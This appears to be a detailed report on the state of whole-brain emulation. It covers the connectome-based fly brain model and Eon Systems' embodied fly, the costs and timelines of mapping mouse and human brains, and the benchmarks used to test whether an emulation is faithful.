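Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *g* is its total synaptic input. When another neuron spikes, *g* jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, up if the synapses are excitatory and down if they are inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage follows more slowly, with a time constant *τ_m* of 20 milliseconds. The voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron spikes at −45. Solving the equations shows that a single jump in *g* raises the voltage by at most 16 percent of that jump. A resting neuron therefore spikes only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once, or if fewer act repeatedly in quick succession.

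Shiu and colleagues fitted only one parameter, the 0.275 millivolts. They tuned it so that the motor neuron MN9 reached about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding appendage. The other values came from earlier work on flies.

The model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them. In an experiment, a modeller makes some sensory neurons fire at a chosen rate and records which other neurons start firing. The modeller can then silence any of those neurons to see what changes. Shiu and colleagues focused on feeding because the relevant taste neurons and motor neurons all lie inside the mapped volume.

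In the model, 45 neurons responded when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 10 times a second, and 455 responded when they fired 200 times a second. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight could activate MN9. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real map, but in only 1 of 100 runs when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths of the connections. The comparison slightly favours the real map, because the modellers had tuned their one parameter to it. Still, a gap this large suggests that the particular wiring matters.

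The model's new predictions are more impressive. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9. When Shiu and colleagues switched them on with light in living flies, the flies extended their proboscises less often to weak sugar. The model also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons could block the response to strong sugar but Ir94e neurons couldn't, and the flies' behavior matched.

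Grooming was a separate test because the modellers had not tuned any part of the model to it. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae trigger a small circuit that makes the fly clean them with its forelegs. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated 147 of these neurons in the model, it identified the main cell types that earlier experiments had found. Two groups of antennal neurons connect to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate the cell, which a person would probably not have guessed from the map, and calcium imaging confirmed the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the other group's effect, but nobody has tested that explanation in flies.

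The model fails to reproduce the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which makes real flies extend their proboscises. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. That can't happen in the model because every neuron starts out silent. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. It omits gap junctions, internal states such as hunger, and all learning, so it is a frozen model in the strict sense.

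### What the 91 percent counts

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 percent agreed with the experiments. Most of the 164 came from one screen, in which they activated 106 cell types with light and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis.

| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

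The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 percent. Answering "no" every time would have scored 87 percent, because only 14 of the types have any effect. The model found 10 of those 14 and had one false positive, which is better evidence of its value. Shiu and colleagues report that without the screen, overall accuracy falls to 84 percent.

That is still very good for a model with one fitted parameter. But the figure mostly counts yes-or-no predictions about two circuits. It doesn't measure how much of the fly's behaviour the model reproduces, or what share of the fly's neurons fire correctly in the model. Shiu and colleagues considered the model's absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate.

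Running the model is no longer difficult. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with about 140,000 neurons running on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Each chip has many small processors that keep memory next to computation and exchange spikes. The researchers merged the synapses between the same two neurons, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections, and rounded the connection strengths to fit the hardware. They checked the result by repeating the sugar experiment. The chips ran the model orders of magnitude faster than conventional simulations, especially when few neurons were active. This speed helps researchers run thousands of virtual experiments, but it doesn't add biological detail to the model.

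### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," and millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is the company's technical account, and it is much more cautious. Eon's team connected the model by Shiu, who is now the company's head of engineering, to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds in a loop:

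1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for instance, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few of the brain's output neurons and converts their activity into commands. One type sets forward speed, two others steer, and MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

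Controllers, rather than the brain model, work out how to move the six legs. Others had already trained these controllers to imitate walking flies, and Eon modified them slightly. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. Eon used a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. The system also includes a model of the fly's visual pathways by Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative", since it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

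*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) makes the most damaging criticism. The body can already walk, groom and feed, so a short script that triggered grooming after dust and feeding after sugar would produce much the same video. Shiu and colleagues had already shown that the brain model links dust to grooming and sugar to feeding without a script, but the video adds no evidence about whether the model is right.

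Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made a related point by connecting the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained the links between the two with reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for doing well, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, who thinks any random network might walk if attached to NeuroMechFly this way.

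The comparison with Eon is imperfect. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says it set the links by hand and the trained controllers sit below them. Peer reviewers of *The digital sphinx* pointed out that Brunton's team hadn't tried a random or shuffled network either. One added that the worm's circuits produce rhythms of their own, which might have helped the fly walk.

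The Verge collected other, blunter replies in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted clearly defined metrics and noted that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University objected that the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths. This slightly overstates the problem, because the model uses predicted transmitters and synapse counts as stand-ins, but these are not measurements of how strongly one neuron affects another.

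Some of the criticism came from Eon's own advisers. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had privately urged the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted his comment. Andregg stood by the claim and said uploading comes in levels. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

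Andregg also credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". On what appears to be a preview version of its website, Eon Systems describes the same number as a match to the fly's neural responses. The number almost certainly comes from Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions, which they made before the model had a body. Eon also says on that site that the virtual fly uses no machine learning, but the walking controllers do.

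### The complete male nervous system

Eon needed ready-made controllers partly because FlyWire covers only the brain. The circuits that coordinate a fly's legs are in the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, and the descending neurons that reach them are incomplete in the FlyWire images.

A newer map fills this gap. In September 2026, Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and their collaborators published in *Cell* a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It contains about 166,000 neurons, and Google Research calls it the largest brain map to date. Because the brain and nerve cord come from one animal, modellers can trace a signal from the senses through the brain to the motor neurons of the legs. The team released the data in 2025, before the paper was published.

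Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, have already used simulations to find a nerve cord circuit that can generate the walking rhythm without rhythmic input. Brunton was a senior author, so she evidently doesn't object to connectome models as such. If someone joined a circuit like this to a model of the brain, the wiring could generate more of the movement that Eon left to trained controllers.

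Recording neural activity is now the weak point in emulating the fly. In 2025 Gauthey and colleagues imaged the whole brain 28 times a second after removing the air tubes that distort light. But each point in their images covers about 10 micrometres in depth, and the cell bodies of fly neurons are only 2 to 6 micrometres wide, so neighbouring cells blur together. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording from the outer layer of the brain, where most of the cell bodies lie and a microscope can reach them. Researchers could then map the same fly's brain to find out which neuron each signal came from.

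Perturbation may be more practical in the fly than the size of its brain suggests. A brain with 140,000 neurons has about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) point out that only about 0.01 percent of pairs share a synapse, which leaves roughly two million to test. This shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. Randi and colleagues found many exceptions to that assumption in the worm, and nobody knows whether the fly is different.

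### Scores and a forecast

The table compares a leading model of each animal with the five criteria for a minimal brain emulation.

| Criterion | Worm: BAAIWorm | Zebrafish: eye-movement model | Fly: Shiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately all neurons | No: 136 of 302 | No: about 3 percent | Yes: about 91 percent |
| Accurate connectome | Partly: real wiring, fitted synapses | Partly: one region | Yes, for the brain without the nerve cord |
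| Diverse cell types | Partly: five checked, the rest inferred | Partly: groups with different transmitters | No: identical neurons apart from their sign |
| Point neurons or better | Yes: compartments | No: firing rates | Yes: point neurons |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the models meets all five criteria. The fly model comes closest, and cell types are the only criterion it clearly fails. Its 127,400 neurons meet the 90 percent threshold in Zanichelli and colleagues' report but not the 95 percent threshold on their website. The later versions with about 140,000 neurons would meet both. Simpler worm models include nearly all the worm's neurons but have less biological detail than BAAIWorm.

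To meet the criterion that fly emulations still fail, modellers would need to know how different types of fly neuron respond to input. The fly has thousands of cell types, and patch clamping them is slow.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute published an article stating that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains could be three to eight years away, or between 2029 and 2034. It attributes the estimate to unnamed "scientists". The estimate may come from Zanichelli and colleagues, because the article is about their report and one of them, Anton Arkhipov, works at the institute. The article doesn't define a full emulation or state any conditions for the forecast. According to the report, progress depends on recordings, perturbations and maps from the same individuals, and on reliable long-term funding for organisations larger than a typical academic laboratory.

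*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, by contrast, says that much of the fly neuroscience community had thought an upload was probably decades away. The two views may concern different kinds of emulation. A minimal, frozen emulation of a fly by 2034 seems likely because the existing model is already close. Emulating a fly that learns, and that responds to new situations as the original would have, requires measurements that nobody has begun to collect on the necessary scale. OpenWorm began in 2011 with a complete connectome and only 302 neurons to model, and 15 years later there is still no faithful emulation of the worm, which is a reason for caution about the early end of the range.

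## When could a mouse or a human brain be emulated?

Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off than emulating a fly's. In September 2026, Google Research described modelling the human brain as out of reach. No whole mouse connectome exists, so every date and price for emulating a mammal is a projection.

### What researchers have mapped

The best mammalian dataset covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons there over more than 18 hours, including some when the mouse was watching video clips. It then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. The resulting map, published in April 2025, contains over half a billion connections, according to Princeton University (2025). The New York Times (2025) reported that some kinds of inhibitory neuron connect only to certain other cells. Rules like this could help modellers infer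 wiring that nobody has mapped.

A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than a cubic millimetre block, as NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* notes. A block that small also cuts off the long branches of many neurons. Allen Institute's *out of the blue* describes the longest brain cell ever measured in a mouse. The block would hold only a fragment of such a cell and wouldn't show where its signals go.

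The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers one cubic millimetre. Google Research and Harvard released it in 2021, after a 61-beam electron microscope had imaged the tissue for 326 days. The map has no matching recordings of neural activity.

Two American projects are now trying to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a little over 2 percent of the whole. A Harvard-led team is mapping part of the hippocampus with a $33 million grant. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in US funding priorities seem to have affected that grant in early 2025, though the work appears to be continuing without it. The Allen Institute is mapping a loop that runs through the cortex and deeper structures, and plans to use two 91-beam microscopes over five years. According to NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, the national programme behind both projects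 is still inviting applications, with a deadline in February 2027. Schons says the programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

Newer mouse results haven't changed this. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that a Swiss and American team divided the mouse motor cortex into 16 subregions in September 2026 after analysing 547 tracing experiments. The team's map shows which regions send signals where, but not which neurons are connected by synapses.

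### Why the largest simulations aren't emulations

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time.

The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI can't resolve single neurons, so they had to guess which neurons connect. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

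A network like this may have the right number of neurons and roughly the right traffic between regions, but its circuits aren't those of any actual brain. In that respect it resembles Shiu and colleagues' shuffled fly model, in which sugar almost never triggered feeding, more than their model with the real wiring. The Fudan simulation is a useful hardware test, but it provides little evidence of how near a human emulation is.

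Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, even if it predicted the scanned activity well. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the combined activity of very many neurons.

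### What a mouse connectome would cost

The standard estimate comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research charity. The report recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, and estimates that proofreading it with current technology might take 100,000 person-years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks down the cost by step. The last column below divides the proofreading cost by 84, PATHFINDER's speed-up on high-quality images.

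| Step | Wellcome estimate | With 84-fold faster proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons by software | $800 million | $800 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $80–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.4 billion |

The estimate of 100,000 person-years to proofread a mouse brain may be too low. At 2,000 working hours a year, it allows just under three hours per neuron, while a pyramidal cell in the cortex takes about 40 hours. Three hours might be enough on average, because most of the mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. But if proofreading costs $1,000 per neuron, as Schons estimates for rodents, the whole brain would cost $70 billion.

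Wellcome's plan also seems to underestimate the cost of imaging. It has 20 electron microscopes running for five years, which works out at $230 to $340 per microscope-hour. Zanichelli and colleagues put the actual cost at $1,000 or more.

Once software does most of the proofreading, the largest remaining cost is the computing needed to align the images and trace the neurons. Payne expects newer methods to cut the cost of tracing 10- to 100-fold. If the whole $800 million computing cost fell by that much, a mouse connectome would cost roughly $300 million to $600 million.

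Payne leads E11 Bio, a non-profit that wants to cut the cost further by making neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, gives each cell a random combination of 18 proteins as a barcode. A mouse has far more neurons than the 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) possible barcodes, but the barcodes mainly need to distinguish cells whose branches run close together. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap in the image. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

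The test, which E11 Bio published in 2025, covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or 1/45,000th of a mouse brain. Payne planned to increase the volume tenfold each year and map a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. At that rate, getting from the test volume to a whole brain would take just under five years, so the plan leaves almost no time for delays.

Schons writes that recent advances could make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million, but later in the article estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure seems more realistic, since the first project must also pay for the microscopes and for fixing whatever goes wrong. Later mouse connectomes might cost tens of millions each.

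### Scanning a human brain

The choice of microscope matters far more for a human brain than for a mouse's because a human brain is so much larger. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) compares electron microscopy with expansion microscopy. The table uses the paper's imaging speeds, and its last column gives the price of enough microscopes to image a human brain in one year.

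| Method | Mouse, one microscope | Human, one microscope | Microscopes for a one-year human scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast electron microscope | 140 years | 333,000 years | $167 billion |
| Expansion with an ordinary confocal microscope | 390 years | 940,000 years | about $280 billion |
| Expansion with a fast light-sheet microscope | 4.7 years | 11,400 years | $3.4 billion |

The figures for electron microscopes are based on continuous operation. At the 65 percent uptime their builders expect, one microscope would need about 200 years to image a mouse brain.

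Researchers have traced neurons in a small piece of mouse cortex with the confocal method, but not yet with the light-sheet method. The estimate of the light-sheet method's speed comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who swelled a mouse's olfactory bulb to twice its normal width and imaged it in ten days. The images were good enough to trace axons but missed some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues calculated how long the scan would take at 4.5-fold expansion, which they assumed would be enough.

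The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition reaches a similar figure, about $4 billion, by a different method. It assumes a microscope as fast as ExA-SPIM, an Allen Institute design, but with finer resolution. Collins and colleagues found that the existing ExA-SPIM would be too coarse even if the tissue were expanded 24-fold. Both estimates assume a combination of speed and resolution that nobody has demonstrated.

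Either price could rise if modellers need to know which proteins sit at each synapse. Researchers can label four to six proteins per imaging pass, so labelling 20 would take four or five passes. The microscopes would then cost roughly $14 billion to $17 billion instead of $3.4 billion, or the scan would take several times longer. Scanning over five years instead of one would require a fifth as many microscopes.

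Storage looks more manageable. Collins and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would fill about 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes), or $2.3 billion worth of hard disks. Finer images could take up a zettabyte, about five times as much. But one compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them much harder to trace. If that works at scale, and computers compress the images as they arrive, the disks for even a zettabyte of images would cost less than $100 million.

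The memo also proposes cutting the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each, and estimates that preparing the tissue would occupy 1,000 to 2,000 people for a year. It estimates that the 6,500 blocks being processed at any one time would expand into 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel, but this is a thousand times too high. A one-millimetre block that swells 16-fold in each direction is 16 millimetres wide, so 6,500 of them would take up only about 27 litres. A harder problem is that no method can yet reliably section brain tissue for expansion without losing some of it at the cuts. Long axons would cross hundreds of these cuts, and a bad join at any of them could connect the wrong neurons.

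### Why learning could cost more than scanning

An emulation that learns also needs update rules, and the memo estimates what it would cost to measure them.

In the proposed experiment, researchers grow a neuron of a known type from stem cells, stimulate it in a chosen chemical environment, wait for a set time and then chemically fix it to see what changed. Each measurement costs roughly $30 to $100. Fixing kills the cell, so tracking a change at ten time points takes ten neurons.

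| Measurements | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows how many measurements modellers would need. If there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each with ten patterns of input, in ten chemical environments, at ten points in time, they need a million measurements. If the result also depends on which of ten kinds of neuron is sending the signal, they need 10 million. Another factor with ten values would raise the number to 100 million, and learning the rules would then cost more than scanning the brain.

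Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain, in which case even 100 million measurements could give the wrong rules. The alternative is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse. A simulation records every step instead of one endpoint, but by the memo's estimate, each virtual measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million.

There are two reasons for optimism. The first is that most of this cost arises only once, because people differ more in their wiring than in their update rules. The second is that a connectome can help researchers study learning. Google Research reports that a team led by Columbia University combined a map of part of an electric fish's hindbrain with other data to produce the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate so far. But the circuit they modelled does one specialised job, predicting sensory signals, so its rules may not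 apply elsewhere in the brain.

### Three forecasts

The oldest detailed forecast is Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and shows how the results are distributed. In each of 100,000 scenarios, a human emulation arrived when the slowest of three requirements was ready:

*T = max(T_hardware, T_start + T_scan, T_start + T_neuroscience)*

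*T_hardware* is the year when a project can afford enough computing power. To estimate it, Sandberg randomly drew a level of biological detail and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, then extrapolated past improvements in computers. He assumed that serious scanning research would begin at a random time, *T_start*, within the next 30 years. Scanning would then take about ten years, give or take ten, and the time needed to understand the scans was much more uncertain.

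In Sandberg's scenarios, the median arrival date for brain emulation was 2064. Half the scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent came before 2040. These dates assume that emulation is possible. In a fifth of the scenarios, computers never became powerful enough. Using a different dataset on computing moved the median to 2059, while assuming steady exponential growth moved it to 2115. Sandberg acknowledged that the inputs were largely his own guesses.

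Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of the scenarios, but the model's hardware dates now look too late because investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, far above Sandberg's $1 billion limit. If the price of computing halves every two years, a budget 100 times larger brings the hardware date forward by about 13 years. The model also left out the cost of scanning, which is now one of the main obstacles.

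Sandberg noted that if hardware were the last obstacle, people would have plenty of warning, because emulations of small animals would work before computers were powerful enough to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience were the last obstacle, the breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of apparent failure. The present looks more like the second case, because computers can already run networks of billions of simple neurons, but no one has faithfully emulated even a worm.

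Based on trends and dozens of conversations with experts, Schons projects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both projections depend on first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He calls these estimates optimistic and says that either emulation could cost ten times as much. The mouse could also take ten years longer, and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

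His human budget also requires prices to fall. Elsewhere in the article, he extrapolates from current costs that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

The memo's dates broadly match Schons's, but it predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Human emulation would then come after human-level AI, and the important question is how quickly AI could finish the job. The memo's most optimistic estimate is about six months, with about $10 billion of equipment and almost everything working the first time, but it describes more than a year as more likely.

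These forecasts aren't independent, because Schons led the 2025 report that the memo mainly relies on, and Sandberg advised on it. The forecasts agree that a human emulation before 2040 is unlikely at the present pace. Schons's range seems the most useful guide to that pace, but the late 2040s should count as an early date rather than a central estimate.

### Would a human soon follow a mouse?

A successful mouse emulation would solve many of the problems of emulating a human brain. Researchers could reuse the chemistry, the tracing software and perhaps many of the update rules. They would also know which measurements an emulation needs. Getting these wrong would be the most expensive mistake with a human brain, because the scan destroys the brain and researchers can't go back to label an important protein they missed.

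The equipment to scan a human brain wouldn't be ready, though. By Collins and colleagues' estimates, five fast light-sheet microscopes could scan a mouse brain in about a year but would need more than 2,000 years for a human brain. Schons's dates put human emulation roughly a decade or more after mouse emulation, which seems reasonable unless spending rises greatly.

Modellers would also have to predict how human neurons behave from their structure, using rules learned mostly in mice. Recording from living tissue would let them check at least some of these predictions in mice but far fewer in humans, so a rule that fails only in primates might go unnoticed until the finished emulation behaved strangely.

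The best argument for emulating a monkey first is that researchers can record from many more neurons in a living monkey than in a person, then map the same tissue and test whether the rules learned from mice still work. The scan would add little to the total cost. A marmoset's brain is less than 1 percent of the volume of a human's and a macaque's is about 8 percent, so scanning a macaque brain in a year would require about $280 million of light-sheet microscopes.

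Emulating a monkey brain first isn't strictly necessary, and smaller experiments could provide some of the benefit, such as recording and mapping a cubic millimetre of monkey cortex as MICrONS did in the mouse. Existing primate work is much coarser. For example, the Allen Institute has a project to trace the long-range connections of hundreds of thousands of macaque neurons, without mapping every synapse. But skipping the monkey would save only a small part of the budget, and would mean trying the whole method on a human brain before any other primate's.

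### How much could AI speed this up?

AI that does research would help most with work that is already digital.

| Step | What AI could improve | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons | Almost all proofreading | Processing the images |
| Learning update rules | Choice of experiments, cheaper simulations | One to three months for each batch of neurons to mature |
| Testing on mice | Fewer failed attempts | About two months per attempt, even on optimistic assumptions |
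| Building microscopes | Design and factory automation | Obtaining lenses, lasers and cameras |
| Scanning a human | Robots to handle the tissue | Several weeks of chemistry, then months of imaging |

Schons doubts that large gains in a few steps would speed up the whole process as much, because its dozens of steps depend on one another. If proofreading takes 90 percent of the time and AI eliminates it, the project runs ten times faster. After that, better AI proofreading saves no more time, and the remaining time depends on chemistry, living cells and machines.

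More money can shorten some of these delays. For example, four times as many microscopes can finish the imaging in a quarter of the time. But to test whether an emulated mouse learns normally over several months, researchers have to observe real mice for that long to know what normal is. They could collect those observations in advance, but only if they already knew what to measure.

The memo's six-month minimum also assumes that thousands of microscopes are available when the human scan begins. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 of the type it proposes, and a three-month scan about 64,000. Manufacturers make a few hundred research light-sheet and confocal microscopes a year. The memo describes expanding production as a modest industrial task because the instruments are fairly simple, but setting up a new factory and its suppliers could easily take longer than six months. AI could design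 the microscope in advance, but someone would have to order thousands before knowing whether the mouse emulation worked.

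## How can observers test whether an animal emulation is faithful?

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a working animal emulation, and that needs to be settled before a mouse emulation's success is used to justify paying for a human brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues name three challenges for the field's next phase, the first of which is that it "lacks standardized evaluation criteria". They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled perturbations, as well as predictions of neural activity.

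The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What passing it rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelike behaviour | A model that can't control the body | A script, or the wrong brain with a trained output |
| Predicting held-out neural activity | A model that misses the recorded patterns | A good forecaster with the wrong circuit |
| Perturbations never used in fitting | Wrong circuits around the neurons tested | A model that is wrong elsewhere |
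| New situations | Memorised responses | A frozen emulation |
| Learning over time | A frozen emulation, or badly wrong update rules | Errors that build up more slowly than the test runs |

A model that passes a stronger test won't necessarily pass the weaker ones. For example, an ordinary AI system can learn new tasks without sharing any circuits with a fly. A claim of faithful emulation therefore needs results from all five rows.

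### Lifelike behaviour

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to show an outsider and the easiest to fake. In *The digital sphinx*, a worm connectome walked a fly's body realistically, even though the body's sensory signals went to randomly chosen worm neurons. All the learning took place in a separate network that turned the connectome's output into leg movements. One peer reviewer added that imitating a short stretch of behaviour may be a simple computational task, even if the animal's brain is complicated.

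Failing a behavioural test is more informative than passing one. If an emulated fly can't walk, something is missing, although the fault may be in the virtual body rather than the brain. Testers can make the test harder by checking whether emulated flies match real ones in how often they stop, how long they groom and how much they differ from one another. But a developer can train a network to match those statistics as well.

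### Predicting a fish's brain activity

Neural activity is harder to fake because a model must match thousands of cells at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is the first public forecasting test that covers most of a vertebrate's brain. It uses the team's two-hour zebrafish recording, with one image of the brain every 0.914 seconds. A projector beneath the fish displayed nine conditions, including drifting stripes, moving dots, flashes and darkness. Electrodes picked up the fish's attempts to swim, and in some conditions the scene moved in response.

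A model receives either 4 time steps of activity (about 4 seconds) or 256 (about 4 minutes) and has to predict the next 32, or about half a minute. Its score at *h* steps ahead is the mean absolute error:

*MAE(h) = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity|*

The average covers every neuron and every possible starting point in the test data. Within each condition except one, modellers train on 70 percent of the data, use 10 percent to choose between versions of a model, and test on the remaining 20 percent. Lueckmann and colleagues reserved the other condition, in which light and dark switched between the fish's left and right, for testing only.

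Two simple baselines show how well a model can score without capturing how the brain works. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other predicts that each neuron will respond to a stimulus as it did, on average, to earlier showings of the same stimulus.

Most models beat both baselines. The best of the original models at short range was a U-Net, a neural network that works directly on the microscope video instead of on a separate trace for each neuron. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) reports that, given 4 steps of activity, the U-Net predicted the next step with an error of 0.0182. The paper also describes an AI agent that matched this score with less than 1/190th of the computing. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier AI system from Google that reached 0.0176, about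 3 percent lower.

Activity values in the dataset run from −0.25 to 1.5, so these errors are about 1 percent of the range. But many neurons barely change from one second to the next, so a model that predicts no change will also have a small error, and an error of 1 percent doesn't mean a model is 99 percent accurate.

The models look much weaker when predicting half a minute ahead. With 4 steps of context, only 53 of 120 runs predicted better than simply using the average response to earlier showings of the stimulus. This weakness disappeared with four minutes of context. In the test condition that no model had trained on, the U-Net kept its advantage only when predicting one step ahead.

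In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) found that only the U-Net consistently benefited from information about other cells. The models that worked on neurons' activity traces gained no clear benefit from combining them, and models that forecast each neuron separately did about as well. This is the most important result for emulation because it shows that a model can score competitively with no connections between neurons, even though such a model isn't an emulation of a brain.

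Nobody knows how much further the error could fall. Brains are partly random, so even a perfect model would make mistakes. To estimate the minimum error, researchers would have to show the same fish the same scene many times, and Immer and colleagues say the recording has too few repeats. Comparing scores across datasets doesn't help either. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a next-step error below 0.02, but it used different fish and predicted the probability of a spike rather than brightness under a microscope.

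### Why many models fit the same recordings

Suppose a circuit has three neurons. A responds to light, B copies A, and C receives input from one or both of them:

*B = A*,  *C = w_A·A + w_B·B*

The weights *w_A* and *w_B* are the strengths of the connections from neurons A and B to neuron C. A researcher records all three neurons and finds that they always fire at the same rate. Since the rates of A and B are equal, C will match them whenever *w_A + w_B = 1*, which is true for infinitely many pairs of weights.

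| Circuit | *w_A* | *w_B* | C's rate when A fires 10 times a second | The same, with B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A drives B, which drives C | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Fork: A drives B and C separately | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork in which B also inhibits C | 2 | −1 | 10 | 20 |

The chain and the fork produce the same passive recordings. But when the researcher silences B, C stops firing in the chain and keeps firing as before in the fork. The last row is more worrying, because passive recordings can't even show whether B excites or inhibits C.

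More recording of the same kind won't help, because A and B never vary independently. In a larger circuit, a neuron might have 1,000 possible inputs whose activity varies in only 50 independent ways. If the neuron adds up its weighted inputs, a modeler could change the weights in 950 independent ways without affecting the fit to the recordings.

If the connectome shows no synapse from A to C, the chain is the only remaining explanation. If it shows both a direct synapse and the chain, the researcher still has to find out how strong the synapses are.

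Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, demonstrated the problem on simZFish, a virtual fish larva that holds its position by sight. They knew its circuit completely because it was simulated. They recorded 36 of its units 1,000 times a second while it watched moving patterns. An AI system then searched for programs that predicted the activity. The best program's average error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods.

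The program had the wrong circuit. In simZFish, one group of units takes its input from an earlier stage of visual processing, but in the program those units mostly drove one another. This error did not hurt the program's predictions on the three patterns used for training, but they got much worse on a fourth. Each eye had already seen motion in both directions, so only the combination across the two eyes was new.

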